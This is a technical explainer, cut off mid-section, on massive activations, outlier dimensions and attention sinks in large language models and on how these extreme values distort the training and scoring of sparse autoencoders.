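# Extreme activations in large language models and their effect on sparse autoencoders

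## The residual stream, and how sparse autoencoders read it

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, nearly all of them small. In LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, the median magnitude at one depth in the model is 0.2 and the largest is 2,622. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported these figures in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and called such values massive activations, which they defined roughly as values above 100 and around 1,000 times the median. A short sentence produces about 40,000 numbers at that depth, and at most four of them are massive.

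Values of this size cause trouble for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), one of the main tools for studying what happens inside language models. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a short list of learned directions, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. Training reduces a squared error, which depends far more on one value of 2,622 than on thousands of values near 0.2. This section explains how a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, stores its numbers, and how an SAE breaks them down into directions.

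### Inside a transformer

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an embedding table assigns each token a vector of $d$ numbers (4,096 in LLaMA2-7B). The vectors then pass through alternating attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. Each block computes an update of $d$ numbers and adds it to the token's vector. This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the idea to the field, according to a course page by Bau Lab.

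Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write one step of the Llama design as

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)),$$

where $h_i$ is a token's vector before block $i$ and $F_i$ is the block. Unrolling the steps gives

$$h_{i+1} = h_1 + \sum_{j=1}^{i} F_j(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_j)).$$

Since this is a plain sum, a huge number that one block adds stays in the stream until some later block adds its negative.

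Engineers call this arrangement pre-norm because the normalisation comes before the block and changes only the block's input. The original transformer normalised after each addition, which rescaled the stream at every step. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-norm as the current standard because the older order makes training unstable. But under pre-norm, nothing routinely rescales the stream. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) derives a scale for the stream that grows linearly with depth under pre-norm and stays constant under the older order. *Peri-LN* (2025) instead describes the growth under pre-norm as exponential, with a "highway" through the whole model once a block produces a large output.

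Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced the normalisation step that Llama models use. It divides every coordinate by the root mean square of the vector:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_j = \frac{h_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}\, g_j, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}.$$

The gain $g_j$ is a learned multiplier. Without it, the output always has length $\sqrt{d}$, whatever the length of the input. An older method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average across coordinates. Zhang and Sennrich dropped this subtraction and got comparable accuracy while cutting running time by 7% to 64%.

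Because the normalised length is fixed, one extreme value in a token's vector shrinks all the others. For example, if a vector has 4,096 coordinates all equal to 0.2, its root mean square is 0.2, so RMSNorm turns every coordinate into 1. If one coordinate is raised to 2,622, the root mean square rises to about 41. The large coordinate then becomes 64, and every other coordinate becomes about 0.005 instead of 1, a reduction by a factor of roughly 200. Real vectors are less uniform than this, but *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports the same pattern in trained models: after normalisation, the vectors of the affected tokens are sparse and almost constant.

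Attention blocks take the normalised vectors and compute from each one a query, a key and a value, all by matrix multiplication. The formula in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each query matches each key, and softmax turns a token's scores into shares by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Scores of 4, 0 and 0 become shares of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. The output is the average of the values, weighted by those shares. A mask restricts each token to itself and the tokens before it, and a block runs many such computations, called heads, side by side. Because the shares must add up to one, a head has no way to attend to nothing. In their 2024 measurements Sun and colleagues found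 that, once massive activations have appeared, most of the attention goes to the tokens that carry them.

The feed-forward block of a Llama model multiplies two projections of the same input:

$$F(\tilde h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde h)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\tilde h)\big).$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the normalised vector, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$ is close to $x$ for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. Such a layer is called "gated" because one projection scales the other. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) tested this family of layers in transformers but does not explain why they work well. Multiplying the two projections can produce extreme values. Where SiLU is close to the identity, doubling the input along a direction that both projections pick up roughly quadruples the output, so an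 ordinary input in that direction can yield a very large number.

### What an SAE computes

Individual neurons are poor units for explaining a network because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. This works as long as only a few concepts apply at a time. If so, any activation vector $x$ should be close to a fixed offset plus a few of these directions, each multiplied by some strength. Researchers can try to learn the directions from a large sample of activation vectors. Bricken and colleagues did this for the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer,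 learning between 512 and 131,072 directions. Researchers now apply the method to the residual streams of much larger models.

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the strengths, and a decoder, which adds the directions back up:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned direction, called a feature. The entry $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ on the current token, and the feature fires when $z_j$ is above zero. The encoder subtracts the bias $b_{\text{dec}}$ and the decoder adds it back, so the features describe offsets from $b_{\text{dec}}$. Some versions leave out the subtraction. They can represent the same functions, since $b_{\text{enc}}$ can absorb the difference, but training starts from a different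 point.

Bricken and colleagues train the SAE to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared error, summed over coordinates. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations times a constant $\lambda$ that sets the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. Halving every activation and doubling every decoder column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Holding each decoder column at length one prevents this.

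### Keeping the list of features short

The L1 penalty grows with the size of an activation, so it pushes the SAE to make activations too small, a bias called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature has to reconstruct the number 1, with $\lambda = 1$. The loss, $(1-z)^2 + z$, is lowest at $z = 1/2$, so the SAE returns half the correct value even though it could return the exact one. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) gives this example and introduces the Gated SAE, whose encoder has two paths. One determines which features fire, the other determines how strongly, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. In models of up to seven billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features as standard SAEs for comparable accuracy.

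JumpReLU SAEs achieve a similar separation with a single path. Each feature has a learned threshold $\theta_j$; values above it pass through unchanged, and values below it become zero. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) pairs this with a penalty on the number of active features, $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_0$, regardless of their size. A tiny shift in a threshold does not change this count, so the penalty provides no useful gradient for ordinary gradient descent. Training therefore uses a straight-through estimator, which supplies an artificial slope in a narrow window around each threshold.

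A more direct method is to fix the number of active features in advance. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use a TopK encoder, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ for each token and sets the rest to zero. The main loss is then just the squared error. It has no term that discourages large activations, and two different sets of $k$ features that rebuild a vector equally well have the same loss.

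TopK keeps the same number of features, $k$, for every token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead keep the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the number of features can vary by token. After training, they switch to a fixed threshold so that a token's result doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. They estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest activation kept in each of several batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same method for all of its SAEs. Under BatchTopK, some tokens use one feature and others more than 80, and the special token that opens a sequence is at the low end. Bussmann and colleagues take this to mean that its vector holds little information. That interpretation is consistent with a vector dominated by a few fixed extreme values, which one feature could mostly reconstruct.

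Each group found that its own design matched or beat the alternatives. Gao and colleagues found that TopK did better than ReLU and about as well as Gated, while *Jumping Ahead* reports that JumpReLU did at least as well as TopK on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU in both models they tried, but on Gemma 2 2B it damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU did only at the sparsest setting.

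### How researchers score an SAE

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features that fire per token. For TopK it is simply $k$.

A dead feature is one that never fires. Researchers have to choose a cutoff in practice, and Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without an activation. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in their runs. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to predict the error that remains after the live features' reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues had used resampling, which periodically resets dead features to match vectors that the SAE reconstructs badly.

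A reconstruction can be close to the original and still omit something the model depends on. To check, researchers replace the residual stream at one depth with the SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$, run the remaining blocks, and record how much the model's prediction loss rises. Some papers convert the rise into "loss recovered", a scale on which a perfect reconstruction scores 100% and a vector of zeros scores 0%. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor SAE scores well. Their largest SAE scores 98.2%, but with it in place, GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

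Splicing also gives a way to rank individual features. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measure a feature's ablation importance by setting its activation to zero inside the spliced reconstruction and calculating how much the model's loss rises compared with running on the complete reconstruction.

### Variance, and why large values dominate it

The most common score for reconstruction compares the SAE's error with the variance of the data, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For example, four tokens might have the two-coordinate vectors (100, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). Their mean is (25, 0), which is not close to any of them. Along the first coordinate, the differences from the mean are 75, −25, −25 and −25, so the variance is 1,875. Along the second, the variance is 0.5, so the total is 1,875.5.

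Principal component analysis finds the directions along which such a cloud of points spreads out most. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction of largest variance after subtracting the mean. Each later component is the direction of largest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. In the example, PC1 is the first coordinate, and its share of the total variance, $w_1$, is 99.97%. In general, PC1 can be any mixture of coordinates.

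The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) divides the average squared error by the total variance:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar x\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean vector and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over tokens. An SAE that always outputs the mean scores 1, and a perfect one scores 0. Now imagine an SAE that gets the first coordinate of the four tokens exactly right and outputs 0 for the second every time. Its average squared error is 0.5 and its FVU is 0.00027. By that score it explains 99.97% of the variance, although it has erased every difference between the last three tokens.

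The squared error is also the training loss, so the same arithmetic applies during training. An SAE that misses the value of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B by 1% incurs a squared error of about 687, while dropping a coordinate of median size adds only 0.04. The 1% miss therefore adds as much error as dropping some 17,000 median-sized coordinates, and the whole vector has only 4,096. Gao and colleagues rescale every vector to length one before the SAE receives it, which stops a few long vectors from outweighing all other tokens. But within a vector that has a massive activation, the large coordinate still accounts for nearly all of the length.

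Trained SAEs show the same kind of effect as the four-token example. The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, explain 99.96% of the total variance but miss 33% of the variance outside PC1.

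## Kinds of extreme activation and how to tell them apart

A coordinate of the residual stream can be extreme at a few tokens or at nearly all of them, and the difference matters for an SAE. A value that is huge at one token and small at the rest adds a lot to the variance, while a value that is large and steady at every token mostly shifts the mean. Researchers found the two cases while working on different problems, and the names for them overlap.

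A massive activation is a single very large value at one token and one coordinate. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose values are large at many or most tokens. Some papers call it an outlier feature or a residual sink, but "feature" here does not mean a direction learned by an SAE. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention, regardless of how large the values in its vector are.

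### Massive activations

Sun and colleagues describe their definition, a magnitude above 100 and at least or around 1,000 times the median, as "loose but broad". The median is that of the hidden state, the set of all the vectors of a text at one depth. They list the largest magnitudes in three open-weight models:

| Model | Largest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th | 100th | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
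| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477.3 | 156.9 | 45.7 | 10.6 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51.0 | 50.5 | 47.1 | 43.5 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,014.5 | 467.8 | 302.8 | 182.8 | 90.8 | 0.3 |

The count is clearest in LLaMA2-13B, where the magnitudes drop by a factor of 15 after the second value, so almost any cut-off in that gap gives a count of two. It is less clear in LLaMA2-7B, where the fifth value, 156.9, is above 100 and about 785 times the rounded median. Sun and colleagues count four, leaving that value out, though a generous reading of "around 1,000" times the median would include it. In Mixtral, even the tenth value is about 600 times the median.

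Tests on 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each showed where the values occur. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers, each made of an attention block and a feed-forward block. Its massive activations appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. They appear at layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B, layer 2 in Mistral-7B and layer 9 in LLaMA2-70B. In the two smaller LLaMA2 models, they arise within a single layer instead of building up over many. The training data for an SAE at almost any middle layer of these models will therefore include them.

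Within a model, the coordinates are fixed. They are 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B, 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B, and 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral. Mistral-7B also has massive activations at coordinate 2070, which Sun and colleagues take as a hint that Mixtral was built from it. The values hardly depend on the text either. Across the 100 sequences, the largest value in magnitude in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 (standard deviation 141), and the second largest averages −1,507 (standard deviation 83).

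*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) applied the same criterion to newer models and again found two dominant coordinates at the first token of each. In Llama 3.1-8B, the values in the early layers are about −301 at coordinate 788 and −275 at coordinate 1384. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model whose SAEs missed a third of the variance outside PC1, they are about −9,057 at coordinate 458 and −5,757 at coordinate 2570. Qwen's largest value is about 30 times Llama's in magnitude, although the models are similar in size.

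The tokens vary more from model to model than the coordinates do, and Sun and colleagues sort the models into three groups:

- In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token has massive activations, whatever word it is.
- In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, the first token has them, and so does the first period or line break.
- In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they also occur at other delimiters and at words with little meaning of their own, such as "and", "from" and "of".

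A list of token types is not enough to find massive activations, because they also depend on a token's position and context. In LLaMA2-7B, the first period in a text has massive activations, but later periods do not. A text without any period or line break has only two massive activations instead of four. In LLaMA2-70B, the token "2" has them in some contexts, such as dates, but not in others. In Mixtral, the tokens with massive activations mostly appear early in a long input.

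Where massive activations appear can also depend on whether the text starts with a special beginning-of-sequence token, which many tokenizers can add. Sun and colleagues left this token out for their main results. Adding it did not change the positions in LLaMA2-7B and 13B, but in Mixtral some massive activations moved to the special token. Fine-tuning a model for chat mostly preserved positions and values, except that in Mixtral the line break no longer had massive activations.

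### Outlier dimensions

The term goes back to work on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. According to Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) in *LLM.int8()*, Kovaleva and colleagues reported outlier dimensions in BERT in *BERT Busters* (2021) and attributed them to LayerNorm. But Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, judge that the BERT outliers largely correspond to the massive activations of current models, since they are closely associated with special tokens.

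Dettmers and colleagues encountered outlier dimensions while trying to run large models with 8-bit numbers. An 8-bit number has about 250 usable levels, and the largest magnitude in the data determines the spacing between them. If the largest magnitude is 60, the levels are 0.47 apart, so a value of 0.2 rounds to zero. A single large coordinate can therefore erase the information in many small ones.

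Dettmers and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier feature if its magnitude is at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and for at least 6% of tokens. They chose 6.0 because accuracy no longer dropped once they processed every coordinate with a value of 6 or more at higher precision. They then set the other two cut-offs so that exactly one coordinate would qualify in their smallest model. In their results, the smallest GPT-2 has one outlier coordinate, which exactly meets both cut-offs.

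In larger models, the coordinates easily meet the criterion. A 6.7-billion-parameter model from Meta has six of them, present in every layer and at 75% of tokens. Together they produce about 150,000 outlier values in a sequence of 2,048 tokens. The most common one has a median value of −40. A 13-billion-parameter model has seven, and the most common one has a median of −58. These values are far outside the usual range of other coordinates, about −3.5 to 3.5, but none would qualify as massive activations.

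The share of affected layers jumps from 62% in a model with 6 billion parameters to 100% in one with 6.7 billion. However, different organisations trained these two models, and the share rose gradually when Dettmers and colleagues ordered all the models they studied by how well they predict text.

Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba's Qwen team, introduced the name "residual sink" for a few fixed coordinates with persistently large activations across most tokens. They give no numerical cut-off. To find candidates, they compute for each coordinate $j$ the average magnitude over all tokens, layers and inputs,

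$$H^{j}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N(D+1)}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\sum_{i=0}^{D}\lvert H^{j}_{i,n}\rvert,$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens and $D$ the number of layers. They then sort the coordinates by this average and plot them, and a residual sink shows up as a stripe running across all tokens.

The plot is essential because the average alone cannot distinguish the two kinds. A coordinate that is 2,600 at one of 1,000 tokens and 0.2 at the rest averages 2.8, the same as a coordinate that equals 2.8 at every token. The median over tokens would distinguish them, since it is 0.2 for the first coordinate and 2.8 for the second.

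Raman and colleagues tried a criterion that adapts to the data. They call a coordinate an outlier channel if its mean exceeds the overall mean by more than $m$ standard deviations of all the values and its own standard deviation is below a limit $\beta$. Their default settings are $m = 4$ and $\beta = 1/3$. The second condition excludes coordinates that are large at only a few tokens, which can't be distinguished from consistently large ones by average magnitude alone.

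This rule can miss outlier dimensions because massive activations inflate the overall standard deviation. In a short LLaMA2-7B text of about 40,000 activation values, the four massive ones raise it to about 16, so a coordinate's mean would have to be about 64 above the average to qualify. Raman and colleagues removed the massive activations before they plotted the outlier channels. The rule also sets an absolute limit on $\beta$, so it would exclude a coordinate that averages about 40 and varies by 5, although most people would call that an outlier dimension.

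### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives an exceptionally large share of attention but carries little information, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies. High attention alone is not enough, because a head may have good reason to concentrate on an informative word. The survey reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads.

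For the first condition, Su and colleagues state a formula. Let $A_{i,j}$ be the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$ in a text of $L$ tokens. Token $j$ is a sink if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} A_{i,j} > \tau\,\mu_A,$$

where $\mu_A$ is the average of these sums over all tokens and $\tau$ is a large constant, for example 1,000. Each token's attention shares add up to one, so the sums add up to $L$ and $\mu_A$ is always exactly 1. The total that one token can receive is at most $L$. With $\tau = 1{,}000$, then, no text of 1,000 tokens or fewer can contain an attention sink, and in a text of 4,096 tokens a sink must receive more than 24% of all attention. Yet Sun and colleagues observed the same concentration of attention in prompts of a few dozen tokens. A cut-off on the share of attention would work at any length.

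The second condition has no formula, so researchers judge it by the kind of token. In BERT, heads often put more than half of their attention on the special markers that open the input and separate its segments. In current language models, the typical sinks are the first token, delimiters and words with little meaning, which are also the tokens where massive activations typically appear. In image models, the sinks are patches of plain background.

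The lists match because the two phenomena are related. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2, and attention concentrates on the first token and the first delimiter from layer 3 onward. But attention concentration is measured in the attention weights and massive activations in the residual stream, and a change to a model's design can leave it with one but not the other.

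### Models that test the definitions

Sun and colleagues checked whether massive activations are just the extreme end of outlier features. They applied Dettmers and colleagues' criterion for outlier features and kept the coordinates that met it in more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

Part of this result follows from the definitions. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, 6% is about 246 tokens, while LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at only two. A coordinate can therefore meet both criteria only if it is also fairly large at hundreds of ordinary tokens. The test shows that coordinates 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B are not large at that many tokens, but this may not hold in other models.

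This distinction does not hold in Qwen3-235B-A22B, one of four open models that Qiu and colleagues compared on the same inputs. At the first token, coordinates 1423 and 1806 both exceed 1,000. Coordinate 1423 is also consistently large at most other tokens, which makes it a residual sink as well. Qiu and colleagues use no numerical cut-off, so this coordinate may or may not pass the 6.0 test. Still, "massive-activation coordinate" and "outlier dimension" cannot be exclusive categories. Such a coordinate creates both problems for an SAE, because its mean is shifted at ordinary tokens and its value at the first token is very far from that mean.

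| Model | Attention sink at a real token | Massive activations | Residual sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | First token | Coordinates 1423 and 1806 | Coordinate 1423 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3-Next | Weaker | None prominent; peak of 38.5 | Coordinate 1572 |
| GPT-OSS | No | No | Yes |

GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in 2025, has a learned sink built into its attention, so a head can put attention weight there instead of on a real token. The model has no attention sinks at real tokens and no massive activations, but it still has residual sinks. Qwen3-Next has a gate that can scale down the output of its attention heads. Its attention sinks are weaker and its largest activation is 38.5, but coordinate 1572 is still larger than all others across tokens.

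Outlier dimensions can therefore exist without massive activations, and removing the cause of one does not necessarily remove the other. Sun and colleagues had already seen a similar case in an image model, MAE ViT-L, where they found no massive activations but uniformly large values in coordinate 927 at every token. Qiu and colleagues picked their four models because they show different patterns, so we can't infer from their comparison how common each pattern is.

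### What a fixed threshold misses

Qwen3-Next fails the test for massive activations because its largest activation, 38.5, is below the threshold of 100. But the absolute size of values in a residual stream is partly arbitrary. If the token embeddings and the output of every block in a Llama-style model were divided by 100, every vector in the stream would become 100 times shorter. RMSNorm would cancel the change before the next block, and the predictions would stay practically the same. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B would fall to 26, so the model would no longer pass the test.

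This rescaling does not change the ratio to the median, so the ratio is the more informative half of the definition. Qwen3-Next's peak would reach a ratio of 1,000 only if the median were below 0.0385, and Qiu and colleagues do not report the median. A drawback of the ratio is that it tends to fall with depth, because ordinary values tend to grow while massive activations stay constant. A value of 300, about the size of the largest in Llama 3.1-8B, has a ratio above 1,000 as long as the median is below 0.3. If the median rises above 0.3 in a later layer, the same value no longer counts as a massive activation.

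It also matters where in the model the researcher measures. Sun and colleagues study the residual stream. Dettmers and colleagues study the inputs of matrix multiplications, which in a pre-norm model are mostly normalised vectors. Before the learned gain, no coordinate of a normalised vector with 4,096 entries can exceed 64, the square root of 4,096, so none could reach a threshold of 100. A coordinate that reaches 6.0 accounts for at least 0.9% of the vector's squared length. In the raw residual stream of LLaMA2-7B, 6.0 is 30 times the median. The counts of 10 and 25 outlier features in the LLaMA2 models are therefore hard to compare with the six and seven that Dettmers and colleagues found in models of similar size.

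The normalisation gain can hide an outlier dimension or create one. In a model that Qiu and colleagues trained, coordinate 304 is a residual sink, and its gain falls as low as 0.004, while most others stay near 1. The model's vectors have 2,048 entries, so with that gain the coordinate's magnitude cannot exceed about 0.2 after normalisation, and a search through the block's normalised inputs would miss it. In LLaMA-13B, Raman and colleagues found that the number of outlier channels rose sharply across the first normalisation, and they traced the increase to the gain.

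SAE researchers usually work on the raw residual stream, so they look at values before normalisation. A threshold on single coordinates can still mislead, because it depends on the axes. Quantization methods sometimes rotate the stream with a Hadamard transform, which spreads large values over many coordinates. A single value of 2,622 in a vector of 4,096 entries becomes 4,096 values with magnitudes of about 41, none of them above 100. The rotation doesn't change the vector's norm, so an SAE that misses it by 1% has the same squared error as before.

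Two measures of the whole distribution stay the same when activations are rescaled or rotated. The first, $w_1$, is the share of variance along PC1. The second, outlier severity, is the length of the mean activation vector divided by the length of the vector of per-coordinate standard deviations.

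## How a trained model produces massive activations

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun and colleagues looked for the source of massive activations by measuring what each block adds to the residual stream. They number the blocks consecutively, so attention blocks are odd and feed-forward blocks are even. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in layer 2, which consists of blocks 3 and 4.

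### One token's path through the network

At the first token of a text in LLaMA2-7B, nothing unusual happens in blocks 1 to 3, and the vector is about as large as any other token's. Block 4 then outputs extreme values in a few coordinates. The residual sum carries them forward almost unchanged, because the blocks that follow typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those coordinates. Near the end, block 62 outputs values of similar size with the opposite sign, and the vector returns to its usual range. Sun and colleagues call block 4 a step-up block and block 62 a step-down block. They found the same pattern in other models:

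| Model | Number of blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Every step-up block in the table is a feed-forward block, but some step-down blocks are attention blocks, including Qwen3 14B's only step-down block. An account of how feed-forward blocks write extreme values therefore does not cover every cancellation.

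Raman and colleagues had already seen the change of sign in 2025, and in their averages the late values nearly cancel the early one in LLaMA2-13B and GPT-2. At coordinate 4743 of LLaMA2-13B, an early layer writes −1,211, and the last two layers write 415 and 824, which add up to 1,239. In GPT-2, the early value is −450 and the two late values add up to 447. The match is worse in Qwen2.5-7B, where the early value is −9,057 and the late values total about 11,870, but that model has two step-up blocks, and the early figure may capture only one of them.

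### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

A feed-forward block has thousands of hidden units. Unit $i$ has a gate row $g_i$ and an up row $u_i$, which it compares with the normalised input $\tilde h$, and a weight $w_{ki}$ with which it writes to output coordinate $k$:

$$F(\tilde h)_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i^\top \tilde h)\,(u_i^\top \tilde h).$$

At tokens with massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that SiLU hardly changes the direction or length of the vector of gate values. Treating SiLU as the identity gives

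$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \tilde h^\top U_k \tilde h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i w_{ki}\, g_i u_i^\top.$$

Each output coordinate thus has its own $d \times d$ matrix. Transposing $U_k$ does not change the result, so the symmetric matrix $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^\top)$ can replace it. A symmetric matrix has $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors $s_m$ of length one, with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$, which turns the output into a weighted sum of squares:

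$$\tilde h^\top S_k \tilde h = \sum_{m=1}^{d} \lambda_m (s_m^\top \tilde h)^2.$$

For the coordinates that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue, $\lambda_k$, is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, so the sum reduces to $\lambda_k (s_\star^\top \tilde h)^2$, where $s_\star$ is the corresponding eigenvector.

RMSNorm gives $\tilde h$ a length of $\sqrt d$, once the gain is folded into the weight matrices. The projection $s_\star^\top \tilde h$ is therefore $\sqrt d\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, and

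$$F(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\, d \cos^2\theta.$$

The paper prints $\lambda_\star\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ at this step, apparently omitting the square from $\lambda_\star(\sqrt{d}\cos\theta)^2$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and an eigenvalue of 0.64, a perfectly aligned token reaches about 2,620, whereas the printed formula gives about 41. Because of the square, a token with a tenth of the alignment gets a hundredth of the output, which helps explain why so few tokens have massive activations.

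The eigenvector $s_\star$ is nearly the same for all the affected coordinates, so a token whose vector points in this trigger direction produces massive activations in all of them at once. The ratio between any two of these activations is the ratio of the corresponding eigenvalues, regardless of the angle between the token's vector and $s_\star$.

A block with $d = 4$ and a single hidden unit illustrates this. The unit's gate row and up row are both (5, 0, 0, 0), and it writes to coordinate A with weight 4 and to coordinate B with weight −2. The trigger direction is the first axis, and the eigenvalues are $4 \times 5 \times 5 = 100$ for A and −50 for B. Normalised inputs have length 2.

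| First entry of input | $\cos\theta$ | Gate and up values | Exact output (A, B) | $\lambda_k d\cos^2\theta$ (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 400, −200 | 400, −200 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.9, −1.5 | 4, −2 |
| −2 | −1 | −10 | 0.02, −0.01 | 400, −200 |

The last row shows a limit of the approximation. SiLU is close to zero when the gate value is strongly negative, so a vector that points the opposite way produces almost no output, whereas a square would give the same output for both directions.

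In LLaMA2-7B, the large eigenvalues arise in much the same way as in the example. The down-projection has a few unusually large weights, and the gate and up rows of the corresponding hidden units are almost parallel. Gating is not essential. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, and the largest activation was 3,369 in a model with an ordinary two-layer feed-forward block, compared with 3,818 in one with gating. When a single linear layer replaced the block, the largest activation was 688 and built up gradually over several layers.

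### What points a token in the trigger direction

Almost any token has massive activations when it comes first in the input. Sun and colleagues tested every vocabulary token at the first position in seven models, and at least 98.4% had massive activations in each model. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values during training. Tokens rarely had massive activations at later positions.

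The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it an attention weight of 1 and returns its own value vector. For this token, the attention block therefore applies the same matrix in every text, and the rest of the text has no influence on the result. According to Sun and colleagues, this matrix turns the first token towards the trigger direction. Llama 2 has learned to send nearly all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary close to $s_\star$. The causal mask does not guarantee this, because a fixed matrix could send different tokens in different directions.

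Periods and line breaks produce massive activations in a similar way. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the gain vector of RMSNorm, so they come out of normalisation unusually large, and early heads make them attend mostly to themselves, much like a first token, which can attend only to itself. Sun and colleagues say this happens regardless of the preceding context, but that doesn't explain why only the first period of a text has massive activations in LLaMA2-7B.

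### A single coordinate, a single weight, a single layer

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single coordinate of the normalised input, rather than a mixture of coordinates, controls whether a massive activation forms. They fed sequences of five random tokens to LLaMA-3.2-1B and looked at the input to the feed-forward block in layer 2. In one sequence, the first token had a value of 8.8 at coordinate 894 and values below 2 in magnitude at every other coordinate. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 at coordinate 894.

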